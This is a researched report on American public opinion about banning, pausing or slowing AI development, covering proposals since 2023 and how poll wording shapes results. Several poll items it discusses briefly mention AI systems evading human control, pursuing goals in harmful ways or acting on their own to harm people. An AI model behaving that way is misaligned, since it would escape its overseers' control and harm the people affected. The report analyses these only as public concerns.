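# Public support for banning AI, and the reasons behind it

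## What would a ban on AI forbid?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. Companies train the most capable systems by using thousands of specialized chips in data centers to process enormous amounts of text and other data until the software performs well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few rivals have released stronger systems every few months since 2023. Some of them want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Polls in the United States regularly find that a majority think AI is moving too fast, and that a smaller but substantial share want companies to stop developing powerful systems.

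A ban is a legal rule, with no fixed end date, that forbids building or using a kind of AI. Pollsters and campaigners use the word more loosely, for laws against superintelligence, limits on police cameras and a county's refusal to grant a building permit. A person can favor any one of these while opposing the rest.

### Proposals since 2023

The best-known early proposal was for a pause, a halt that lasts for a set time or until a review is complete. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, made it in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a March 2023 open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Nine days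 later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff suggested judging a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it, an idea that later proposals took up.

In October 2025 the institute went further and published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement sets no end date, and the prohibition would last until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

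Bills in Congress followed in 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. In September, Sanders and Casar announced a broader bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules. The same day, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards body publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents. Common Dreams pointed out that companies could ignore those guidelines.

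### What each ban would cover

None of these proposals would outlaw AI research in general, the broadest possible meaning of "ban". The Future of Life Institute said, in its answers to questions about its letter, that the letter did not imply a "pause or ban on all AI research and development".

A less sweeping ban would forbid only AI systems more powerful than today's, so existing products would stay on sale. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, asked about a ban of this kind that would last until research proves the more powerful systems safe. The same wording would have described a much stricter ban in 2023, because the systems available in June 2026 were far more powerful than GPT-4.

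Bans on superintelligence would allow more AI systems, and how many depends on the definition. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked Americans whether they supported "banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". The 2025 Statement concerns AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's definition is broader and includes systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that its president Greg Brockman said might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right, a ban at that level could cover a product already on the market.

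Enforcement would widen the ban further. Nobody can inspect for a kind of machine that does not exist yet, so governments would have to forbid the steps toward it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work out what that involves. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants superintelligence stopped, and they propose a coalition of states under American and Chinese leadership with these rules:

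- No one may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs need neither.
- No one may keep more than 16 H100 chips (Nvidia's, worth about $500,000 together in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.
- Some research into better algorithms becomes illegal, because better algorithms yield stronger AI from the same computation.

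People could keep using the AI they have. But a treaty against superintelligence with this limit would stop companies from using the same methods to train models that the public already uses. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal may be picturing a far-off machine rather than a rule like this.

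Bans on particular uses of AI leave the technology itself legal, and several are already law. The European Union's AI Act, as summarized by Bullock and colleagues, bans real-time biometric surveillance to identify people, manipulative AI, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet and security cameras. Some American local governments forbid their police to use facial recognition. The same survey also included an item on "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", which concerns a property of the machine, regardless of its power or use.

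Proposed bans on data centers also vary widely in scale. Bullock and colleagues asked about a global ban on centers "large enough to train AI systems that are smarter than humans", whereas the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether to allow a data center in their own area. A worldwide ban would stop the training of new systems, while a local ban may only move the building to the next county. The U.S. Senate draft falls between the two. It applies nationwide to any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and to sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI work. Because companies use such sites to run chatbots as well as to train them, the measure would limit ordinary AI services along with the most advanced research.

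### Bans, pauses, slowdowns and standards

Besides its target, a measure specifies whether development stops and, if so, what would allow it to resume. The wordings below come from Bullock and colleagues, the AI Policy Institute, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September 2026 national survey of adults.

| Measure | Effect on development | Sample wording |
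|---|---|---|
| Ban | Stops, with no end date | "banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" (Bullock and colleagues) |
| Conditional ban | Stops until someone meets a stated test | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate control" (AI Policy Institute) |
| Pause | Stops for a set time or until a review is complete | "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
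| Slowdown | Continues at a lower speed | "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" (Bullock and colleagues) |
| Mandatory safety standards | Continues for companies that comply | Companies must "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" (Quinnipiac University Poll) |

A pause is easy to confuse with a conditional ban. Quinnipiac's wording describes a pause, because an evaluation can be completed even if its result is bad. A halt until AI is "proven safe" is a conditional ban, because only a favorable result lifts it. Sponsors do not use the terms this way. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults, included the option of an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. The AI Policy Institute calls its own ban temporary on the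 same grounds. The data center moratorium is also a conditional ban, because it ends only when Congress has passed laws on product safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment, and has expressly lifted it.

Even supporters of the 2025 Statement disagree about what to call it. Hardin reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell has a point, since a developer who met the conditions could go ahead, but how much this differs from a ban in practice depends on how hard the conditions are to meet. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and expect that a halt might last for decades. People who endorse the statement can therefore expect anything from a year's delay to never seeing the technology built.

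### How to read a poll

A poll estimates what a whole population thinks from the answers of a thousand or so people. This works if the sample is random, meaning that everyone in the population has an equal chance of being selected. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Frequently Asked Questions* page cites the pollster George Gallup's comparison to soup, in which a spoonful is enough to tell how the whole pot tastes. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers and try unanswered ones at least three times, according to the poll's *Methodology* page. AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organization, interviews members of a standing panel that the organization recruits by random selection. Pollsters then weight the answers so that, if too few young people took part, for example, each young person's answer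 counts for more.

An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys. Such panels are cheap and quick, and the AI Policy Institute used them to complete its June survey in two days. Weighting can correct the sample for age, education or past vote, but not for whatever else sets volunteers apart, and people who fill in online surveys may well differ from other people in how they feel about computers. A sample described as "nationally representative" may still have this problem. Bullock and colleagues use the phrase for a sample from commercial survey panels that matches the census on age, income, region and similar traits.

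The margin of error measures how far a poll's result is likely to be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. If 40% of a sample support something and the margin is 3 points, the true figure is probably between 37% and 43%. For a simple random sample and an answer near 50%, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, or 3.1 for a thousand people. Weighting makes it larger. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of 2.9 points for AP-NORC's September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, where the simple formula gives 2.1. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), the full report of the Future of Life Institute's poll, gives 2.2 points for 2,000 people. That matches the formula with no allowance for weighting, so the smaller margin doesn't indicate a better poll. Margins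 are larger for subgroups, at about 7 points before weighting for an age band of 200 people.

A poll's margin of error doesn't account for the effect of how a question is asked. Fox News warns in its own polls that question wording and order can also influence results. Two question formats matter most for bans. A support-or-oppose question presents a single proposal, and some people will agree with almost any statement in a survey, a tendency known as agreement bias. A forced choice makes respondents pick between two policies, so the share who pick a ban depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute offered mandatory standards as the alternative to a ban in one question and no regulation in another.

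Surveys can guard against agreement bias by asking a question both ways. Bullock and colleagues had people rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with one statement supporting regulation to slow AI down and another opposing it, then reversed the second score and averaged the two. Their three statements about bans all began with "I support", so the figures for bans are not adjusted for agreement bias in this way.

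### Who pays for the polls

A poll's sponsor chooses the questions, any description that comes before them, and the headline, so its interests matter even when the interviewing is sound. The Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen publish polls or collections of polls on AI and also campaign on it. Pew Research Center, Gallup, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac do not campaign on AI. Quinnipiac University pays for its own polls and does none for candidates or organizations. Gallup often works with partners, including Bentley University and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in AI.

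Campaigners' influence on polling shows most clearly in how they interpret the answers. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", based on a poll in which 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The other 95% included people who were unsure and people content to let companies proceed as usual. The AI Policy Institute's report presents support for a ban over no regulation as mainly a rejection of having no rules, which suits the institute's case for mandatory standards. The institute also published its full results and the wording of every question, so readers can judge that interpretation.

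Results from neutral pollsters can also reach the public through campaigners. In an April 2026 memo, Public Citizen (2026) gathered findings favorable to regulation from Gallup, YouGov and others. Each figure may be accurate, but readers can't tell from such a collection what the polls left out of it found.

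## How many people want AI development stopped?

About three in ten American adults want companies to stop developing powerful AI when pollsters also offer slowing down as an option. Roughly six in ten think AI is moving too fast, and a similar share agree to a ban on smarter-than-human AI when pollsters offer no milder option.

### Stopping or slowing down

The newest figures come from a Quinnipiac University Poll published on September 30, 2026. Interviewers asked people which of four options came closest to their view of what AI companies in the United States should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing development down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

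That puts 77% of adults in favor of slowing or stopping development, including 30% who chose stopping. The stopping option describes a pause, so the 30% probably includes both people who would be satisfied with a few months of testing and people who never want companies to resume. Support for a permanent ban on powerful AI is likely to be lower. Respondents may also have interpreted "powerful" differently, with some thinking of today's chatbots and others of a future machine.

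CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Similarly, in the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, more than double the share who wanted AI development stopped.

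One likely reason for the gap is that people also expect a lot of good from AI. CBS News found both worry about AI and optimism about scientific advances. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, which the research firm Bryson Gillette carried out between September 29 and October 5, 2025, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts. The most persuasive risk on the firm's list, that systems would pursue their goals in harmful ways, convinced 64% that such AI was a bad idea.

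### Support for banning superhuman AI

The same poll has the most detailed figures on superintelligence, which its questions called superhuman AI. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop it. Another 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Sixteen percent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous.

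The Future of Life Institute's poll and Quinnipiac's both found 30% support, but for different policies. The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll chose a halt on any AI they considered powerful, lasting until a safety evaluation, while the 30% in the Future of Life Institute's poll chose a permanent ban on superhuman systems only. Someone who is happy with current AI but never wants a superhuman one could support the ban and not the halt.

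Bryson Gillette adds the 30% and the 34% together and describes 64% of adults as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. The total is a fair count of the people who would forbid companies to build it now, since nobody has yet shown that such a system would be safe. But the total overstates how many object in principle, because more than half of the 64% say they would let development go ahead if researchers found convincing evidence of safety.

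Support for stopping less advanced AI is only a little lower. The firm asked the same question about "expert-level" AI, meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Of those asked, 57% said it should never be developed, or only once it is safe, and 17% wanted development to go ahead as normal or faster. This suggests that much of the public's resistance doesn't depend on AI becoming better than everyone at everything. Bills that cover AI as capable as people, like Sanders and Casar's, may lose little support by setting this lower threshold.

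Support for an immediate pause until developers prove safety was also high in this poll, at just under two-thirds. But respondents rated several approaches separately, and nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two figures total well over 100%, so at least a third of adults must have supported both. Those people want more caution than there is now, but they have not chosen between stopping AI and regulating it.

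Most adults (67%) thought that someone would develop superhuman AI, and only 23% thought that technical limits or governments would prevent it. Since 30% wanted nobody ever to build it, some of those people must either expect someone to build it anyway or be unsure.

The highest figures for an outright ban are older and come from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Bullock and colleagues' article also uses. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, 63% of American adults supported banning smarter-than-human AI and 69% supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences.

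Support for a ban did not necessarily halve between 2023 and 2025, because the two surveys offered different choices. AIMS asked respondents about a ban by itself, whereas the Future of Life Institute also let them say that development should wait for proof of safety. Many of the 63% who supported a ban in 2023 might well have chosen to wait if they had been given that option. That 63% is very close to the 64% who chose either a ban or waiting in 2025, although the surveys used different samples.

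### Why "too fast" is not support for a ban

Polls on the speed of AI get more attention than any of these, and far more people say AI is moving too fast than want it stopped. In AP-NORC's poll of September 24–28, 2026, 64% of adults thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, as Labow reports, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Another 27% were content with the pace, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune.

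Other pollsters have found similar majorities this year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% held that view, 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov uses an opt-in panel and Pew and AP-NORC do not, which may explain some of the difference.

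Two polls of registered voters gave lower figures. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports six in ten, for a question about the "use" of AI rather than its development. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of 1,502 voters surveyed in September said AI was moving too fast. They also ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so many of them may not hold that opinion strongly. The survey was conducted for a new organization that Alex Bores launched after losing a race for Congress in which the AI industry had opposed him.

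All these questions are about the speed of AI development, and none is about what the government should do. Someone who answers "too fast" might want a ban, safety tests, help for workers who lose their jobs, or less AI in schools. People may also give that answer out of surprise. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people can say that and still welcome the development.

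Two polls from the same month give a rough idea of how many of the people who think AI is developing too fast want it stopped. AP-NORC finished its interviews two days before Quinnipiac published its results. Even if everyone who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll would also have told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, they would make up less than half of AP-NORC's 64%. The comparison is imperfect because the pollsters interviewed different people, but a sampling error of a few points would not change the conclusion by much.

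Fortune reports that in AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. Since 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, at least a tenth of adults must hold that view and also want the government to make innovation a high priority. The overlap could be much larger.

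Several other polls with large majorities for caution gave people no way to choose a halt:

- In May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to take their time and avoid errors, even at the cost of later breakthroughs, and 23% preferred speed and accepted that mistakes would happen, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025).
- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach. Two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China.
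- In August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

Anyone who wanted AI banned had to pick the slow, careful or strict answer in these polls, or not answer at all. The majorities for those answers therefore include an unknown number of people who support a ban. They are probably a minority, since voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred mandatory standards to each alternative they were offered.

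### Has support grown since 2021?

To measure a change in opinion, pollsters must ask the same question in the same words at different times, and few have done this for a ban. The main exception is the AIMS survey. The Sentience Institute asked the same questions of 1,232 adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 others in April and May 2023. Some of the questions were about banning technologies related to sentience. Anthis and colleagues conclude that Americans became more opposed over that period to building AI with a mind of its own.

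Between the two surveys, in June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause a few weeks before the second round of interviews. Two surveys a year and a half apart cannot show which of these events mattered, or whether people's own use of chatbots mattered more.

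A ban on sentient AI also differs from a ban on powerful AI, because a very capable system might feel nothing. Some respondents may have been thinking of systems that companies were already building, since one in five adults in 2023 believed that some AI systems were already sentient. The 63% support for banning smarter-than-human AI is a single figure from 2023, so it can't show a trend.

The best repeated questions since 2023 are about people's general view of AI, and they show that hostility fell and then rose again. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A poll that began in 2025 would have shown a sharp turn against AI, although opinion had only returned to about its 2023 level.

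Quinnipiac's shorter series covers only the recovery. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In September 2026 it was 53%, which the Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed. These figures are higher than Gallup's mainly because Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose in 2026. In both series, opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026.

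Rutgers University found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Support for a ban may well have risen too, but none of these questions was about a ban. People who have become angrier may want tighter regulation, or may simply use AI less.

Comparing polls that ask different questions can easily produce a false trend. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and a March 2026 poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that it needs to slow down. Support for a slowdown has not necessarily fallen by six points, because YouGov surveyed voters in the first poll and Ipsos surveyed Americans in the second, with different wording. For similar reasons, the close match between Pew's 63% in February 2026 and AP-NORC's 64% in September is weak evidence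 of stability. Pew counted unsure respondents separately, and there were enough of them to affect the other percentages.

### The main figures

All the figures below are for the United States, so they don't measure support for a ban in Britain, the European Union or China. International surveys of worry about AI are not a substitute, because far more Americans are worried about AI than want it stopped.

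| Measure | Wording or position | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on powerful AI | "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | September 2026 | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Slowdown | Slow AI development down | September 2026 | 47% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Ban on superhuman AI | Nobody should ever develop it | September–October 2025 | 30% | Bryson Gillette |
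| Conditional ban on superhuman AI | Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | September–October 2025 | 34% | Bryson Gillette |
| Conditional ban on advanced AI | Immediate pause until safety is proven | September–October 2025 | Just under two-thirds | Bryson Gillette |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | Support for a ban, with no alternative offered | 2023 | 63% | Anthis and colleagues |
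| Ban on sentient AI | Support for a ban, with no alternative offered | 2023 | 69% | Anthis and colleagues |
| View of the pace | AI technology in the U.S. is developing too quickly | September 2026 | 64% | Labow |
| View of the pace | The pace of AI development is too fast | May 2026 | 71% | Tech Newsday |
| View of the pace | AI is advancing too quickly | February 2026 | 63% | Pew Research Center |

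## How much does support depend on the question asked?

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters about the same ban on more powerful AI in two questions. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards.

### Bans, standards and no regulation

The 1,007 likely voters compared three policies, two at a time. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the descriptions they read, which were roughly these:

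- No regulation: people who use AI for illegal purposes would bear all the responsibility, and the companies that produce it would face no additional rules.
- A ban: building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proves that such systems would be safe.
- Standards, which the survey called "regulatory guardrails": companies would have to build protections against extreme risks into their most advanced models, so that AI could not help make bioweapons or evade human control.

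Respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The ban was chosen by 63% of voters over no regulation, but by only 21% over standards. So at least 42% of voters chose the ban only when standards were not on offer. The share could be slightly higher, because a few people may have preferred the ban to standards but no regulation to the ban. Some of the 42% may have become unsure rather than switching to standards, since 13% of voters were unsure when choosing between the ban and standards. Even if all of those unsure voters had earlier chosen the ban, at least 29% of voters switched from the ban to standards.

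This arithmetic assumes that the same people answered both questions. They apparently did, because the institute marks questions that only part of the sample answered, such as the one about 2024 vote choice, and it did not mark these two. However, the institute says it split the sample for some of its wording experiments. If it also did so here, 42% would still be a reasonable estimate for all voters, but with a larger margin of error.

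Standards also appealed to some people who opposed a ban. The share choosing no regulation was 17% when the alternative was a ban and 8% when it was standards, so about half of those who preferred no regulation to a ban did not prefer it to standards.

Part of the appeal of standards comes from how they are described. Voters read that advanced models would have to include guardrails that keep AI from evading human control, which implies that companies know how to build them. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, think nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligent system. Voters who believe the description would expect standards to protect them as well as a ban, without having to give anything up. Those who doubt it may see little difference between the two policies, because a company couldn't legally build a model without the guardrails.

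The ban was also mild. It was conditional rather than permanent, and it left existing products alone. Both the ban and the standards would eventually allow more powerful AI if it is safe, but only the standards would let companies build it while researchers are still working out how to make it safe. A permanent ban on the same systems would probably have received less than 21% support against standards, and might not have reached 63% against no regulation.

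Neither description mentioned a drawback, so voters who chose the ban did not read that it might delay new medicines or let Chinese companies take the lead. The AI Policy Institute says its central questions presented regulation together with the counterargument. Several questions in the survey do warn of red tape or slower innovation, but the three comparisons above do not.

The earlier questions may have increased support for both the ban and standards. If people answered the questions in the printed order, they had already read about AI and bioweapons twice and considered a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI. They then chose between standards and no regulation. The next question replaced standards with a ban, so some people who wanted standards may have picked the ban as the closest option left.

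The AI Policy Institute had already asked nearly the same three questions in a January 2025 poll of 1,228 people, reported in its *AIPI Toplines*.

| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 48% to 18%, 34% unsure | 63% to 17%, 19% unsure |
| Ban or standards | 20% to 58%, 22% unsure | 21% to 66%, 13% unsure |
| Standards or no regulation | 73% to 7%, 20% unsure | 78% to 8%, 14% unsure |

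Between two polls taken 17 months apart, the share of people who preferred a ban to no regulation rose by 15 points, while the share who preferred a ban to standards rose by only one. The share who preferred no regulation stayed about the same, so the 15-point rise seems to have come from people who had been unsure. Differences between the polls could account for some of this. The later poll covered only likely voters, who tend to have firmer opinions about politics. The earlier one described stricter standards, under which a government board had to certify each advanced model before its release. Still, a general swing toward bans should have raised support for a ban over standards by more than one point.

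### The same experiment on data centers

The June 2026 survey also asked parallel questions about data centers in voters' own communities. If there were no AI-specific rules for the data centers, 57% wanted to keep new ones out and 21% would let them in. If the AI systems inside had to meet safety and other requirements, 38% wanted to keep new ones out and 47% would let them in. At least 19% of voters therefore opposed local data centers only when there would be no AI-specific rules.

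The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims that a majority supports a local data center once guardrails come with it, but the figure is 47%. It also argues that opposition depends less on the data centers than on whether they come with rules. Yet the local ban kept two-thirds of its support when the question included rules (falling from 57% to 38%), while the ban on more powerful AI kept only a third (falling from 63% to 21%), which suggests that opposition to local data centers is firmer. The guardrails in the question covered safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, and none of them would reduce a data center's noise or its use of electricity and water.

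The institute reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails, but the only other option in that question was a data center without guardrails, so respondents could not reject the data center. When the alternative was a local ban, Democrats split evenly, with 44% on each side.

Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports a similar preference for regulating data centers over blocking them. In December 2025, building data centers in a way that protects consumers and the environment had net support (the share in favor minus the share against) of 44 points. Trying to slow or stop construction had net support of 4 points, although the statement proposing this also included the claims that data centers raise costs and enrich "tech billionaires".

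### A ban on research

A ban does not always poll better than no regulation. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-aligned think tank, asked people to choose between banning research to improve AI and leaving AI unregulated. The result was close to a tie, with 30% choosing the ban, 34% choosing unregulated AI and 36% unsure. Seven months earlier, the ban in the AI Policy Institute's question had won by 30 points.

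The difference in support is probably a reaction to what each ban would forbid. The AI Policy Institute's version lets research continue, and that research is how the ban could be lifted. A ban on research to improve AI would rule out much of the work that could make AI safer or more useful in medicine, and in the Future of Life Institute's poll the great majority of adults considered curing diseases a good reason to develop advanced AI. The large number of unsure people does not explain the difference, since almost as many were unsure about the AI Policy Institute's question in January 2025.

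An older survey also suggests that research bans are unpopular. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024), 22% of Americans supported a ban on new AI research, 35% opposed one, and 43% took neither side.

The wording of the unregulated option also matters. The AI Policy Institute specified that producers of AI would face no additional regulation and that users would carry all the responsibility. Many voters must have found that unfair, including some who would not object to the word "unregulated" by itself.

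### Questions with no alternative

Much of the reported support for bans and pauses comes from questions that ask whether people favor a single proposal. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of adults favored such a pause in the summer of 2025. That is more than three times the share who later chose the AI Policy Institute's rather similar ban over standards. A little under half of the pause's supporters favored it only "somewhat", and they are probably the most willing to choose another option when offered one.

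The gap is even larger in the AI Policy Institute's own June 2026 survey, where 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is also a conditional ban, so at least 61% of voters agreed with one conditional ban but then did not choose another when they could choose standards instead. Smarter-than-human AI may have sounded more dangerous to them than the next model from OpenAI. The first statement also left out the words "ban" and "illegal", and voters only had to agree with it, not choose it over an alternative.

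Agreement bias can inflate such figures. The 2023 AIMS survey allows a rough estimate of how much, because it included two opposite statements about a slowdown. The Sentience Institute reports that 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These add up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with both.

Suppose true support is S percent and agreement bias adds b points to agreement with each statement. Then S + b = 71 and (100 − S) + b = 37, which gives b = 4 and S = 67. Correcting for the bias lowers support for a slowdown from 71% to 67%, still a clear majority. If the bias was the same for the AIMS statements on bans, support for banning smarter-than-human AI would fall from 63% to 59%. The bias could well have been larger there, since people are more likely to agree out of habit when they have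 never thought about a subject.

The way the researchers counted answers may matter more than this bias. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) combine "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree" in the percentages for these statements, and leave out everyone who had no opinion. The 63% is therefore a share of people with an opinion, and the share of all adults is lower. If one adult in ten had no opinion, 63% would become 57% of all adults. If slightly more than one in five had none, it would no longer be a majority. Both choices are acceptable, and the report states them, but "63% of Americans support a ban" overstates the support the survey found.

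Pauketat and colleagues included people who were unsure in the total when calculating the 69% support for a six-month pause, but not when calculating support for a ban. The pause's lead over the ban was therefore probably more than the six points that the published figures suggest.

The AIMS survey found similar levels of support for measures that would have very different effects. Support was 71% for regulation that slows AI, 63% for banning smarter-than-human AI, and 64% for a global ban on data centers large enough to train it. A global ban on "robot-human hybrids" had 72% support, but the survey did not define the term, which read literally could include someone with an AI-powered artificial limb. The Sentience Institute acknowledges that it is unclear what people had in mind. Questions like these seem to measure a general wish for caution about AI, and they are a poor guide to which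 policy people would choose.

### Neutral wording

In April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause in three differently worded questions, and between 58% and 61% supported it. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, then asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version of the question and estimated support at 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

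Rethink Priorities changed two things to make people feel less pressure to agree. YouGov had mentioned in one of its questions that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had. Rethink Priorities also added the view of technology leaders who disagreed. Adding that view can hardly explain the lower support, because YouGov had included an opposing argument in one of its versions and still found 60% in favor and 21% against.

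Compared with that version, support in Rethink Priorities' poll was 9 points lower, opposition was 4 points higher, and the share taking neither side was 5 points higher. An explicit neutral option might explain why more people took neither side, since those with weak views could choose it, but it would not by itself increase opposition.

Differences between the samples could explain as much of the gap between YouGov and Rethink Priorities as the wording does. A few months later, the AIMS researchers repeated YouGov's pause questions and found 69% in favor, at least 8 points more than YouGov had. That gap is about as large, even though the wording was the same. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, or the AIMS sample may have already been more worried about AI. AIMS respondents were also answering a long series of questions about AI risk. Rethink Priorities' result shows that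 around half or more of people still support a pause under neutral wording, but it can't show how much that wording lowered support.

### Support after hearing both sides

Most people answer polls about AI policy without having heard much of the debate. In a July and August 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, people first read a briefing on each proposal and judged how convincing they found arguments for and against it, then gave their own view. Experts from both sides had checked the material. The results are in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

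One proposal put to 1,202 adults was an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. They read that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and that a country that gave them up might be at a disadvantage against enemies that did not. Between 60% and 64% found each argument against the treaty convincing. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for it convincing, including the risk that the weapons would get out of control. After reading both sides, 74% wanted the United States to work toward the treaty and an international agency to enforce it.

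At least a third of the adults must therefore have supported the treaty despite finding an argument against it convincing. This is good evidence that people can take objections to a ban seriously and still support the ban.

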